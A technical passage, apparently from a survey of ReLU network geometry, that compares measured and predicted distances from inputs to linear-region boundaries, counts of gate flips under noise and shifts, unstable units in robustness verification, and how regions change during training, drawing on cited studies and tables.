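| 64 | 33.00 | 33.08 |
| 64, 64 | 54.33 | 53.92 |
| 64, 64, 64 | 69.06 | 68.72 |
| 128, 64 | 86.33 | 86.17 |
| 64, 128 | 75.67 | 74.71 |

The last three networks all have 192 units, but those with more units in early layers have more pieces. The density falls with depth here because B halves at each layer while A grows, so deeper pre-activations are flatter and further from zero.

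This is not true of every initialisation. Under He initialisation γ is 2, so B stays constant and A grows in proportion to depth. The density then falls with depth near the origin but rises further out. For a bias variance of 0.1, the density at t = 1 is 0.07 in the first layer and 0.12 in the fourth. For any A and B, the density integrates to 1 over the whole line, so each unit flips about once. Hanin and Rolnick had observed the same number of flips per unit along infinite lines through the input space of digit classifiers at initialisation.

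The formula also applies to a straight segment between any two inputs. Özkan and Hirsch tested this with networks of two layers of 64 units on the Breast Cancer Wisconsin dataset, which has 30 measurements of cell nuclei per case. Before training, the formula gives 47.1 flips between two malignant cases, and they measured 46.5. Between a malignant and a benign case, it gives 71.0, and they measured 70.6. Training raises one of these counts and lowers the other.

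When the biases are small compared with the inputs, the formula gives an expected number of flips equal to N times the angle between the two inputs, as seen from the origin, divided by 180 degrees. The counts above correspond to angles of roughly 66 and 100 degrees. Multiplying all features by a common factor flips very few gates, since it does not change the input's direction. At initialisation, an exact explanation can therefore still hold after a large change in an image's overall brightness, even if its radius is tiny.

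Özkan and Hirsch also show that a switched-off layer rarely merges activation regions into a larger linear region. In a random network with one input, the probability that a later layer of n units is entirely off at a given gate flip is 2^−n, or about 5 × 10^−20 for 64 units.

A corresponding formula gives the boundary area for inputs with more features. In networks with two, three and five inputs, simulated areas were between 97% and 101% of the predicted ones. For networks with many inputs, He initialisation and small biases, the formula gives 0.4/s per unit in every layer, which supports the assumption behind the estimate of 0.63s/N.

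### Distances along a data manifold

Realistic images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. Researchers often idealise them as lying on a manifold, a curved surface whose dimension m is far lower than that of the input space. Such a surface has zero volume, so we can't learn anything about it from an average over a volume of input space. Tiwari and Konidaris (2023), in *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, extended the results of Hanin and Rolnick to this setting. They measure distance along the manifold, so that every point on the way to the boundary is also valid data.

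Their lower bound on the mean distance is again proportional to 1/N, but it has two new constants. One accounts for the manifold's curvature, and the other for how a gradient changes when projected onto the manifold's tangent space. Only the part of a unit's gradient in the tangent space matters, because the input can move only in those directions.

The part of the gradient that lies along the data manifold is usually small at initialisation. If the gradient points in a random direction, the factor of √(D/m) for random subspaces from the previous section applies too. With D = 784 pixels and a manifold of dimension m = 10, a given boundary is then about nine times further away along the data than in the worst direction. The bound of Tiwari and Konidaris doesn't capture this gain, because its projection constant is the largest norm of a projection matrix, which is 1 for every manifold in the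 usual operator norm.

Tiwari and Konidaris tested the theory on two curves, a circle and a tractrix (a curve with a sharp cusp), using networks with 26 hidden units. Both curves crossed roughly 26 regions, with the tractrix crossing more. They attribute the difference to the projection constant, but it may instead reflect where each curve lies relative to the origin. When they placed the circle in higher-dimensional input spaces, the average distance to a boundary hardly changed. This fits the idea that the dimension of the data matters more than the number of input features.

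They also trained a network on MetFaces, a dataset of faces from paintings, and used an image generator to produce gradual transitions between pairs of faces. These transitions crossed fewer regions per unit length than straight lines between the same images, whose intermediate points are not realistic faces. But the network was trained on random labels, so the result may not apply to ordinary classifiers.

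### How many neighbours a region has

The radius depends on the nearest boundary, but a region can have many others. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves that in a fully connected network with d inputs, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, whatever the width and depth. Unlike the results on area and distance, which require random weights, this one holds for all weights except a set of measure zero, so it applies to trained networks too.

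The proof adds one unit to the network at a time. Suppose the boundary of a new unit cuts through k existing regions. Each of these regions splits in two, which adds k regions and k borders between the halves. The new boundary also adds a border wherever it splits an old one in two. The k new borders form a surface of dimension d − 1, which is divided into pieces where it crosses the old borders. By the theorem in d − 1 dimensions, there are at most (d − 1)k such crossings. The number of borders therefore rises by at most dk whenever the number of regions rises by k, so it never exceeds d times the number of regions. Each border belongs to two regions, so a region has at most 2d borders on average.

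In a grid of cubes, each cube has 2d faces, so the average number of neighbours is exactly 2d. The six regions of the example network share seven borders, so they have 14/6, or about 2.3, neighbours on average, which is below the limit of 4 for two inputs. In trained networks with four inputs, where the limit is 8, Gaines and Bi found averages of 7.3 for one layer of 16 units and 7.9 for four such layers.

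This limits how many conditions a user needs to describe where an exact explanation is valid. If N is much larger than 2d, most of a region's N inequalities are redundant. A model with eight features has at most 16 non-redundant inequalities per region on average, even with thousands of units. The theorem is less useful for images. For a network with 784 inputs and 1,200 hidden units, it gives a limit of 1,568, but no region can have more than 1,200 neighbours.

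The average also gives every region equal weight, regardless of its size or whether it contains data. Gaines and Bi found that in networks trained on housing prices, digits and photographs, regions with training data tended to have more than 2d neighbours. For the two image datasets, they examined only the last few layers, with 5 and 10 inputs. They cannot yet fully explain this tendency.

### Trained weights, real inputs and the spread around the mean

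The 1/N law has been proved only for random weights. Hanin and Rolnick's area formula holds for any weights and biases with a joint probability density, which could include those produced by training from a random start. But training can increase the gradients, and it can make a bias depend so closely on the other parameters that its conditional density has a very high peak. Either change weakens the bound, and the theorem doesn't limit how large these changes can be. In the first version of their paper, Hanin and Rolnick wrote that the theorem "holds throughout training". In the later version, they write that the stability they observed during training does not follow directly from the theorem.

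Training also makes the weights depend on the data. Before training, the weights are independent of the input, so the unit-by-unit argument applies to a real image as well as to any other input. Training might move the boundaries towards the training examples or away from them, and either shift would barely change an average over a volume.

The results are mostly about averages. Hanin and Rolnick left the variance to future work, and Özkan and Hirsch do not prove that individual networks stay close to the expected count. The tube argument limits how often very small radii occur, since at most 5% of cases can have a radius below a tenth of 1/(4λ). It gives no similar limit for large radii, so a minority of inputs in unusually large regions could account for much of the mean radius.

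Özkan and Hirsch also keep the number of input features fixed while the layers grow wider, but an image often has more pixels than any fully connected layer has units. Convolutional layers raise a different problem, because each filter counts as a separate unit at every position. The first layer of the image classifier ResNet-50 applies 64 filters at 112 by 112 positions, giving 802,816 units. For random weights and s = 1, the estimate of 0.63s/N is less than a millionth. The true radius could be considerably larger, since a filter receives similar patches at neighbouring positions and the resulting boundaries probably cluster.

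## Measured radii around real inputs, compared with perturbations that matter

In ordinary networks trained on handwritten digits, the nearest region boundary is usually closer to an image than the smallest change a pixel can record. For an 8-bit pixel, that change is 1/255, or about 0.0039, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and is called a grey level. In the most detailed measurement so far, the median region radius is 0.0006 in the 2-norm.

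Most of the measurements date from 2019 and 2020 and are of small networks. Nobody appears to have published exact radii for a network large enough to classify ordinary photographs well, although a study from November 2026 gives an upper bound on the radii for one such network.

### Average distances on MNIST

Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST to test accuracies between 95% and 98%. For each network, they computed the distance from each of 10,000 points to the nearest boundary and averaged the results over 12 training runs. The mean distance stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, so the 1/N law seems to hold for these trained networks too.

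Hanin and Rolnick drew each pixel of the 10,000 points from a normal distribution with that pixel's mean and variance in the training data, so the points were blurred noise rather than real images. When they repeated the experiment with training images and with test images, the results were similar. On average, then, real digits were about as far from the nearest boundary as noise with the same pixel statistics.

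Individual distances varied far more than the averages. In a network with four layers of 16 units, they spanned many orders of magnitude.

### The radii of 10,000 test images

Lee and colleagues computed the radius for every MNIST test image in a network with four hidden layers of 300 ReLU units and 98% test accuracy. The figures below apply to pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and would be 3.2 times as large on the normalised scale used for training.

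| Norm | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 | 0.0091 |
| 1-norm | 0.0022 | 0.0053 | 0.0106 | 0.0866 |

With N = 1,200, the range from 0.4/N to 1.5/N is 0.00033 to 0.00125. The two studies therefore agree well, provided that Hanin and Rolnick also measured distances with pixel values between 0 and 1.

The 2-norm figures closely fit an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.0009. Its quartiles are 0.00026, 0.00062 and 0.00125, and the largest of 10,000 draws is typically about 0.009. Distances to the nearest of many independently scattered boundaries would be expected to follow such a distribution. About one distance in 100 would then be below a hundredth of the mean and one in 10,000 below a ten-thousandth, but hardly any would be more than ten times the mean. That would explain why individual distances span so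 many orders of magnitude. The fit also suggests that a few images in enormous regions do not dominate the mean, since the largest 1% of distances would contribute only about 6% of it.

A mean radius of 0.0009 is about 1.1/N. For independently scattered boundaries at initialisation, the estimate of 1.25s/N gives 0.0010 on the normalised scale, where s is 1, and 0.0003 on the pixel scale. The radii in the trained network are nearly three times as large as the pixel-scale estimate. Lee and colleagues did not report radii before training, so it is unclear how much of the difference training caused.

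They also measured radii for their recurrent network, which identifies speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels. A recurrent network uses the same units to process a sequence one time step at a time, and each step adds a new set of gates. This network had 512 leaky ReLU units and the recordings had 7 to 29 steps, so each region depended on 3,584 to 14,848 gates. The median radius was 0.000061 in the 2-norm and 0.000177 in the 1-norm, and the largest 2-norm radius was 0.00044.

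The median 2-norm radius is about a tenth of the MNIST figure, and there are 3 to 12 times as many gates, roughly as the 1/N law predicts. The comparison is only approximate because the inputs are acoustic measurements on a different scale, and Lee and colleagues did not normalise them.

### Comparison with changes to an image

The table below gives the 2-norm size of several changes to an MNIST image and divides each by the median radius of 0.0006.

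| Change | 2-norm size | Multiple of the median radius |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 32-bit rounding error in every pixel | 0.0000008 | 0.001 |
| One grey level in one pixel | 0.0039 | 6.5 |
| Typical 8-bit rounding error in every pixel | 0.032 | 50 |
| One grey level in every pixel | 0.11 | 180 |
| Noise of 1% of full brightness in every pixel | 0.28 | 470 |
| Half the brightness range in 16 pixels | 2 | 3,300 |
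| 0.2 in every pixel, an adversarial budget | 5.6 | 9,300 |

Even the largest of the 10,000 radii, 0.0091, is only a twelfth of the size of a one-grey-level change in every pixel.

The 1% noise level represents noise in a camera sensor. Light arrives in discrete photons, so a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons has a random error of about the square root of 10,000, which is 100 electrons, or 1%. The relative error is larger in dim light.

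The row with 16 changed pixels gives a low estimate of the distance from a test image to the nearest training image. Two people rarely write a digit so similarly that only 16 of the 784 pixels differ by half the brightness range, so most test images are probably more than 2 away from any training image.

### Changes to a single pixel

The table overstates the effect of changing a single pixel, because the radius is measured in the direction of the nearest boundary. That direction usually involves many pixels, so changing one moves the image only slightly towards the boundary.

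The 1-norm radius is exactly the size of the smallest single-pixel change that reaches a gate's boundary. Its median is 0.0053, or about 1.3 grey levels, so for at least half of the test images, any one pixel can be raised or lowered by a grey level without flipping a gate. For at least a quarter of the images, the radius is no more than 0.0022, or 0.6 grey levels, so changing some pixel by one grey level does flip a gate. Some of these changes may be impossible in practice, such as making a black pixel darker. For the image with the largest radius, any one pixel can change by 22 grey levels without flipping a gate.

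The 1.3 grey levels are a total over all pixels in the image. Changing every pixel by one grey level adds up to 784 grey levels, about 580 times the median 1-norm radius.

### Random noise

Independent random noise in each pixel moves an image towards or away from a given boundary by roughly the noise's standard deviation per pixel, so this is the value to compare with the radius. Rounding to 8 bits changes each pixel by up to half a grey level. If all errors in that range are equally likely, their standard deviation is 0.29 grey levels, or 0.0011, which is almost twice the median radius.

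If every pixel had such an error, rounding would push an image with the median radius across its nearest boundary about 30% of the time, and it could also push it across any of the other 1,199 boundaries. Rounding affects MNIST images less than photographs because most of their pixels are exactly black. With the sensor noise from the table, the probability of crossing the nearest boundary alone rises to 48%, just below the maximum of 50%.

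### Adversarial budgets

An adversarial budget limits how much an attacker may alter an image, usually by capping the max-norm, the largest change in any one pixel. Lee and colleagues did not report max-norm radii, but each must lie between 1/28 of the 2-norm radius and the full 2-norm radius. The median max-norm radius is therefore between 0.005 and 0.15 grey levels.

The median max-norm radius is probably near the lower end of this range, at around 0.007 grey levels, because the gradients seem to be spread over many pixels. The median 1-norm radius is about nine times the median 2-norm radius, and the ratio would be about eight if the gradient of the nearest unit had independent, normally distributed entries.

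*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives an idea of current budgets. It evaluates a method for proving that a network's prediction cannot change within a given budget. For two small convolutional networks on MNIST, the budget is 0.004, or about one grey level. For a larger one, trained with a method that makes such proofs easier, it is 0.2, or 51 grey levels. Even the smaller budget is at least six times, and probably more than 100 times, the median max-norm radius in the network of Lee and colleagues.

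These budgets concern the predicted class, which can stay the same after many gates have flipped. A proof that the prediction is stable therefore doesn't show that the explanation remains exact over the same range.

### Rounding inside the computer

Rounding the input to 32-bit numbers is harmless for this MNIST network on nearly all images. Between 0.5 and 1, 32-bit numbers are 0.00000006 apart, so rounding shifts a pixel by at most half that. The total shift across all 784 pixels is at most about 1/700 of the median radius. A few images might lie close enough to a boundary for rounding to matter, since the distances seem to follow an exponential distribution.

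Many systems save memory by using shorter number formats such as the 16-bit bfloat16. Between 0.5 and 1, bfloat16 numbers are 0.0039 apart, or about one grey level, so converting a bright pixel to bfloat16 can cause as large an error as rounding it to 8 bits. Later layers also round their results, which can flip a gate even when the input is exact.

### Narrow regions that extend far

A small radius means at least one boundary is near, but the region may still extend far in other directions. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, studied whole regions in MNIST networks with three layers of 1,024 units. They scaled pixels to the range −1 to 1, so their distances are twice what they would be on a scale from 0 to 1.

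They computed the insphere of each region, the largest ball that fits anywhere inside it. Regions containing test images usually had larger inspheres than regions where the predicted class changes on the way from a test image to the average image of another class. Batch normalisation led to the smallest inspheres. In a convolutional network with 12,512 units, trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, batch normalisation and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) both made the regions narrower.

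The radius of an insphere can't replace the radius around an image, because it can be larger or smaller. It tends to be larger because the insphere's centre can be anywhere in the region. But Zhang and Wu also required every point of the insphere to be a valid image, which can make it smaller, because a ball centred on an image with a black pixel would include values below black.

To see how far the regions extend, they took 1,000 test images and searched each image's region for ten valid images, one for each class, that the network gives the highest probability of belonging to that class. They then recorded the distance from the test image to the furthest of these ten. In networks without batch normalisation or dropout, this distance averaged 24 to 26, or 12 to 13 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On that scale, two valid images can be at most 28 apart.

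If the radii in these networks are similar to those Lee and colleagues found, a typical region extends in some direction about 20,000 times the distance from the input to the nearest boundary. An exact explanation can therefore hold for some very large changes to an image but fail after a tiny change in another direction.

Inputs in the same region can also receive different predictions, which Hanin and Rolnick had suggested was unlikely. Zhang and Wu found that, with the lower of two learning rates, the region around a test image contained inputs from 8.8 of the ten classes on average. With the higher rate, the average was 1.1.

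### How many images share a region

Lee and colleagues found that each of the 10,000 test images lies in a different linear region of their MNIST network. They counted distinct activation patterns, which give an upper bound on the number of regions the images occupy, and distinct gradients, which give a lower bound. Both counts were 10,000, so no two test images have the same exact explanation.

Other networks give similar results. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri et al., 2020) examines four networks trained on MNIST, from a single hidden layer of 128 units to ResNet-152, and reports that even in simple networks, fewer than 1% of inputs share a region with another input. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei et al., 2021) finds that almost every linear region contains at most one training example across a variety of models.

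These counts are weak evidence about the radius. Two different digits are so far apart that they would usually fall into separate regions even if every radius were hundreds of times larger. For a network of 128 units at initialisation, the angle formula from the previous section gives 14 gate flips between two inputs 20 degrees apart, and a single flip separates them. The counts do show that an explanation computed for one image rarely applies exactly to another in the dataset.

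### Larger networks

Recent research on regions has mostly measured quantities other than radius. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, examined two-dimensional slices of small networks' input space, each passing through three images of different classes. For an ordinary classifier, they counted 12,817 regions on MNIST, with a mean area of 0.12, and 78,178 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, with a mean area of 0.024. These areas cannot be converted into radii, because a slice contains only two of the 784 independent directions and usually misses the direction of the nearest boundary.

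The best evidence on a large network comes from Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*. They studied seven image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. One of them, ResNet-50, is a ReLU network. For 1,000 photographs from the ImageNet dataset, they compared the actual change in the encoder's output with the change predicted from its gradients. They recorded the departure scale, the perturbation size at which the length or direction of the actual change first differs from the prediction by more than 10%.

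The prediction is exact within the region radius, so ResNet-50's departure scale is an upper bound on that radius. The bound is tightest in the direction in which the gradients predict the largest change in output. In that direction, ResNet-50 had already departed from the prediction for at least half of the images at the smallest perturbation tested, a 2-norm of 0.01. The median radius is therefore at most 0.01. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, a change of this size is 0.0066 grey levels per value.

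Changing every input value by one grey level produces a perturbation with a 2-norm of 1.52, at least 150 times the median radius. The typical 8-bit rounding error has a 2-norm of 0.44, at least 44 times the median radius. Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested versions of ResNet-50 trained against attacks with 2-norm budgets from 0.03 to 5. The smallest budget is at least three times the ordinary network's median radius, and the largest is at least 500 times.

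ResNet-50's median departure scale in random directions was 0.15 grey levels, a 2-norm of about 0.23. This is a much looser bound on the radius, because random directions seldom point straight at the nearest boundary.

The true radius could be far below 0.01. A perturbation may cross many boundaries before the network's response differs from the prediction by 10%, and the previous section's estimate for random weights gave a radius of less than a millionth for the first layer alone. The radius would be hard to find by testing ever smaller perturbations, because the change in output eventually becomes comparable to the rounding errors of 32-bit arithmetic. Szymkowiak and colleagues had to exclude a few of their smallest perturbations for some images for this reason.

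In networks with even more units, rounding alone could move an input into a different region. The largest network listed in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* is VGG-16, with 13,555,712 units. If the MNIST range of 0.4/N to 1.5/N applied to it, the mean radius would be between 0.00000003 and 0.0000001. Storing a photograph in 32-bit numbers can shift it by up to about 0.00001, at least 90 times the mean radius, so a computer could not reliably determine which region contains the original image. This extrapolation is speculative, since the radius may shrink more slowly than 1/N in convolutional networks.

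## How many gates flip under a perturbation of realistic size

Faint pixel noise probably flips at most about 1% of a network's gates, while shifting a small photograph by three pixels flips up to about a third of them. Both changes are far larger than the region radius, which measures only the distance to the first flip.

### An estimate for random weights

For random networks with small biases, Özkan and Hirsch's formula gives a first estimate of the number of flips as the number of units times the angle by which the input turns, divided by 180 degrees. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a typical MNIST image has a 2-norm of about 9.4. Random noise is nearly at right angles to the image, so noise of size δ turns the input by about the angle whose tangent is δ/9.4. The table applies the formula to 1,200 units, the size of Lee and colleagues' MNIST network.

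| Random change in every pixel | 2-norm size | Angle | Expected flips | Share of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.032 | 0.2° | 1.3 | 0.1% |
| One grey level up or down | 0.11 | 0.7° | 4.5 | 0.4% |
| Noise of 1% of full brightness | 0.28 | 1.7° | 11 | 1% |
| 0.2 up or down | 5.6 | 31° | 206 | 17% |

The 1% noise moves an image by 470 times the median radius but flips only about 11 gates, because a random direction runs almost parallel to most boundaries. The noise may flip even fewer gates in a trained network. Lee and colleagues measured radii nearly three times as large as the estimate for random weights, and if all boundaries near the images were that much sparser, the noise would flip about four gates.

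### Flips along lines

Hanin and Rolnick counted the regions of MNIST networks during training along whole lines in input space, each passing through the origin and a randomly chosen training image. The counts are exact because they worked through one layer at a time, calculating where its units split the existing pieces of the line. The number of regions stayed close to the number of units, averaged over six training runs with 100 lines each.

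Part of this result follows from geometry. The boundary of a first-layer unit is a hyperplane, and an infinite line crosses it exactly once unless the two are parallel, so only deeper units could have had more or fewer crossings.

The total also doesn't show how many crossings are near the image. Before training, the biases in these networks had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so almost all first-layer crossings were close to the origin. Half were less than about 0.2% as far from the origin as the image was. Training changes the biases and could spread the crossings out.

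Black and colleagues found a similar concentration in a hidden layer of the trained image classifier InceptionV1. They scaled an image's activations up and down and estimated the density of boundaries along the way. The density peaked about halfway between the original activations and the origin, and fell as they scaled the activations up. The untrained network had no such peak.

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, counted crossings closer to real images and in larger networks. Earlier studies had often sampled points at equal steps along a path and counted the distinct activation patterns, which misses any region that lies between two samples. Gamba and colleagues instead move from one boundary to the next:

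1. Pass the input and the direction through the network together, with every gate locked in its current state, to find the directional margin.
2. Move the input by that distance, update the activation pattern and repeat until the pattern matches that of the end point.

In the example network, a path from (1, 0.8) to (1, −0.2) takes two such steps. Gate z3 turns off after a distance of 0.4 and z1 after another 0.4. The path therefore passes through three activation regions, although the output is −1 in both the second and the third.

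Rounding errors make very short steps unreliable, so the algorithm ignores any boundary closer than a minimum step of 0.000001. About 2% of the regions it found were no longer than this, and it may have skipped others of similar size.

Gamba and colleagues applied the algorithm to two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. One was a VGG-type convolutional network with about 28,800 units, calculated from its layer sizes. The other was a narrow version of the residual network ResNet18, with about 139,000 units. For each of 1,024 training images, the researchers made eight copies, shifted them to points on a circle with a radius of 4 pixels, and joined neighbouring copies with straight lines to form a closed loop.

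The average loop crossed about 78,000 boundaries in the VGG network and roughly four times as many in the ResNet, or 2.7 and 2.2 crossings per gate, respectively. A gate that flips on a closed loop has to flip back before the end, so each gate contributes an even number of crossings. The averages would be exactly 2 if every gate flipped once and then flipped back.

Each of the eight segments connects two copies of the image shifted about three pixels apart. A segment crosses about 9,800 boundaries in the VGG network and 39,000 in the ResNet, equal to 34% and 28% of the number of units. If some gates flip more than once, the share that end in a different state is lower than these percentages. A three-pixel shift leaves the subject recognisable, but it moves everything by a tenth of the image's width and changes many pixel values considerably, so it is a far larger perturbation than sensor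 noise.

On a VGG segment, 1,000 equally spaced samples can land in at most 1,000 of the roughly 9,800 regions. Adding up the gates that differ between neighbouring samples gives a better count, because it misses only gates that flip and flip back between two samples.

The exact method is slow. Gamba and colleagues note that an average VGG loop crosses about as many regions as there are forward passes in 200 epochs of training. They made the computation practical by processing 1,024 segments at once.

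Gamba and colleagues compared ResNets of increasing width and found that wider networks always had more crossings, up to several hundred thousand per loop. They consider such counts a poor measure of how nonlinear a network is, because neighbouring regions can have nearly the same affine function.

### Differences between pairs of images

Black and colleagues also compared pairs of images by their activations in a layer of InceptionV1. For each pair, they counted the gates from that layer onwards that differed between the images and divided the count by the distance between the activations. This density was slightly lower for images of the same class than for images of different classes. The difference was statistically clear, grew in later layers and did not appear in an untrained network.

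The densities are relative to the average over all pairs, so they don't give a number of flips. The method also misses any gate that flips twice between the two images. The experiments on the language model GPT-2 used activation patterns to group tokens with related meanings, but did not count the gates that differ between tokens.

### Unstable units in a ball

Verification research provides a different count. A verifier tries to prove that no perturbation within a budget changes a network's prediction, and the main difficulty is units that could be on or off within that budget. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) call a unit unstable at an input if some allowed perturbation flips its gate.

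No single perturbation in the ball can flip more gates than there are unstable units. Enlarging the ball can only add unstable units. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, derive the corresponding rule for the intervals that verifiers compute.

Finding the exact range of a deep unit's pre-activation is hard, so verifiers compute an interval that is certain to contain it. If the interval includes both negative and positive values, they count the unit as unstable. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, uses only the previous layer's intervals.

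In the example network, suppose each feature can change by up to 0.25 from (1, 0.8). Then z1 lies between 0.3 and 1.3, and z2 between 0.2 and 1.2. Since z3 = 2 ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + 0.3, interval arithmetic gives it a range of −0.3 to 2.7, which includes zero, so z3 counts as unstable. Its true range is 0.2 to 2.2, so its gate cannot flip. No input reaches −0.3 because that limit combines the smallest z1, which requires a low x1, with the largest z2, which requires a high x1.

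Xiao and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units. The network has about 4,800 units in total for MNIST and 6,200 for CIFAR-10. The perturbation budgets below limit how much each pixel can change.

| Data | Budget per pixel | Training | Unstable units | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 (25.5 grey levels) | Adversarial | 1,518 | 32% |
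| MNIST | 0.1 (25.5 grey levels) | Adversarial, sparse and pruned | 278 | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 grey levels | Adversarial, sparse and pruned | 360 | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 grey levels | Adversarial, sparse and pruned | 666 | 11% |

Adversarial training means training on perturbed images that are hard for the network to classify. The pruned networks have fewer unstable units partly because Xiao and colleagues permanently fixed any gate that was in the same state for more than 90% of the training images.

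Instability increases with depth. In the pruned MNIST network, linear programming classifies 2% of the units in the first layer as unstable, 12% in the second and 32% in the third, though some of these units may be stable. Interval arithmetic, which gives looser bounds, produces almost the same counts for the first two layers but gives 70% for the third.

All of these figures come from networks trained to resist perturbations, and ordinary networks probably have more unstable units. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* that the ordinary training objective places no constraint on the units, which can leave many of them unstable. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports that adversarial training alone considerably increases the number of provably stable units.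 In one network from that study, trained for a perturbation budget of 0.1, the number of unstable units rose sharply as soon as the perturbation budget exceeded 0.102. A count at the training budget can therefore be far too low for slightly larger perturbations.

A calculation for random weights suggests what to expect without such training. If every pixel of an MNIST image can change by one grey level, about a fifth of the units in a fully connected first layer are unstable. With a budget of 0.1, nearly all of them are. (This ignores the limits on valid pixel values.)

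Yet randomly raising or lowering every pixel by one grey level flips only about 0.4% of the gates, roughly a fiftieth of the unstable ones. A unit counts as unstable if the perturbation that affects it most would flip its gate, but that perturbation has little effect on most other units. Even an attacker who chooses the perturbation usually can't flip all the unstable gates at once.

### From unstable units to a number of regions

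Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, bound the number of regions in a ball by counting the unstable units, whose gates might flip within it. If there are C unstable units, the ball contains at most 2^C activation patterns, and so at most 2^C regions. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses the same reasoning to explain why an exact verifier's work can grow exponentially with the number of unstable units.

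To find C, Zhu and colleagues calculate layer by layer how far each unit's value can move within a 2-norm ball of radius r. As long as the earlier units remain affine, they combine the weights exactly and multiply the norm of the resulting gradient by r. Once an earlier unit may switch, they add its largest possible movement times the absolute value of its weight. This assumes that all such units reach their worst values together, so C can be too large.

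Even with the correct C, the bound can be too high because it counts every combination of gate states, including any that do not occur. In the example network, z2 and z3 are unstable in the ball of radius r = 0.5 around (1, 0.8), so the bound is four regions. The ball contains only three, because z3 cannot be off when z2 is off.

The gap widens quickly with more units. Suppose 16 flat boundaries are at right angles to one another, each r/2 from the centre of the ball. By Pythagoras, a point beyond k of them is more than (r/2)√k from the centre, so no point in the ball is beyond more than three. The ball therefore contains 697 regions, whereas the bound is 2^16, or 65,536. All 16 units are unstable, but no single perturbation flips more than three of them. For the 278 unstable units in the pruned MNIST network, the bound is about 5 × 10^83.

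The bound is exact when C is zero, since the whole ball then lies in one region. The algorithm gives C = 0 precisely when r is smaller than the region radius, because no earlier unit can then switch and every step of the calculation is exact. Zhu and colleagues tested the algorithm with r = 0.4 on images of the digits 0 and 4, reduced to 6 by 6 pixels. They report that balls around training images tend to contain more regions than balls around arbitrary points, but they compared upper bounds rather than actual counts.

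### Regions in two-dimensional slices

Hanin and Rolnick counted roughly 40,000 regions for a 192-unit network on a plane through three training images, of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They calculated every boundary inside a square on this plane, so the count includes regions too small for sampling to find. Dividing a plane with 192 straight lines gives at most 18,529 regions, so a count near 40,000 requires bent boundaries, some of which cross each other more than once.

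A slice contains many more regions than there are flips on any one path through it. If the regions are roughly equal in size and shape, a straight path across the square crosses about √40,000 = 200 of them. This is again about one flip per unit, but over a distance comparable to that between different digits.

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and Balakrishnan, 2023) gives an exact method for larger networks. It computes all the regions and decision boundaries in a chosen part of the input space, for any network with piecewise linear activations. This part is usually a bounded two-dimensional slice, and *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) describes an efficient extension to more dimensions as future work.

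Black and colleagues took a slice through InceptionV1's activations for three images, sampled it on a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 points, and counted the gates that differed between neighbouring points. Boundaries were densest in the area between the three images, where points are mixtures of their activations that real images may never produce. Slices through pixel space have the same problem, since a plane through images of a handwritten 0, 1 and 2 consists mostly of blends that nobody would write. Counts over a whole slice therefore describe the network mainly on unrealistic inputs, and can differ from the number of gates that flip when a real image changes slightly.

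## How regions near the data change during training

Region boundaries move as a network learns, and researchers have reported results that seem to conflict about how they move. Some found that the regions around the data grow early in training and then shrink. Others found that after very long training the boundaries move away from the data and gather where the predicted class changes, or that training removes boundaries from some paths between data points and adds them to others. These researchers trained their networks for different lengths of time, looked at different parts of the input space and counted different things.

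### The first 20 epochs

Hanin and Rolnick trained their MNIST networks for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data. The mean distance to the nearest boundary rose quickly and then fell more slowly, staying near 1/N throughout. The number of regions along lines dipped slightly and then recovered. In a plane through three training images, the regions also expanded and then contracted.

In a network with four layers of 16 units, the full distribution of distances was almost the same before training, after one epoch and after 20 epochs, apart from a slight shift towards larger distances.

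After plotting the distance against test accuracy, they speculated that a network might first learn general patterns, which requires few boundaries, and then memorise individual examples, which requires small regions around them.

Zhu and colleagues also trained for 20 epochs. Their upper bound on the number of regions in a ball around an image fell for several epochs and then rose, and the average distance to the nearest boundary rose and then fell. Both trends were clearer around training and test images than around random ones.

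They also counted the images for which the upper bound was one, which guarantees that the whole ball lies in one region. This number almost always grew until the network converged, though in some runs it declined slightly before the end. So on balance, the boundaries moved away from the training images.

This result follows the same images over time, so it does not contradict their finding that balls around training images tend to contain more regions than balls elsewhere when both are measured at the same time. Part of that difference may exist before training, because random networks with small biases have fewer boundaries per unit length around inputs with a larger 2-norm. One of their comparison sets consisted of images with random brightness in every pixel, which have a larger 2-norm than mostly black digits.

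### Long training and region migration

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, trained networks for far longer to study grokking, in which a network starts to perform well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. In one experiment, they trained a network with four layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps of 200 images each, or 20,000 epochs.

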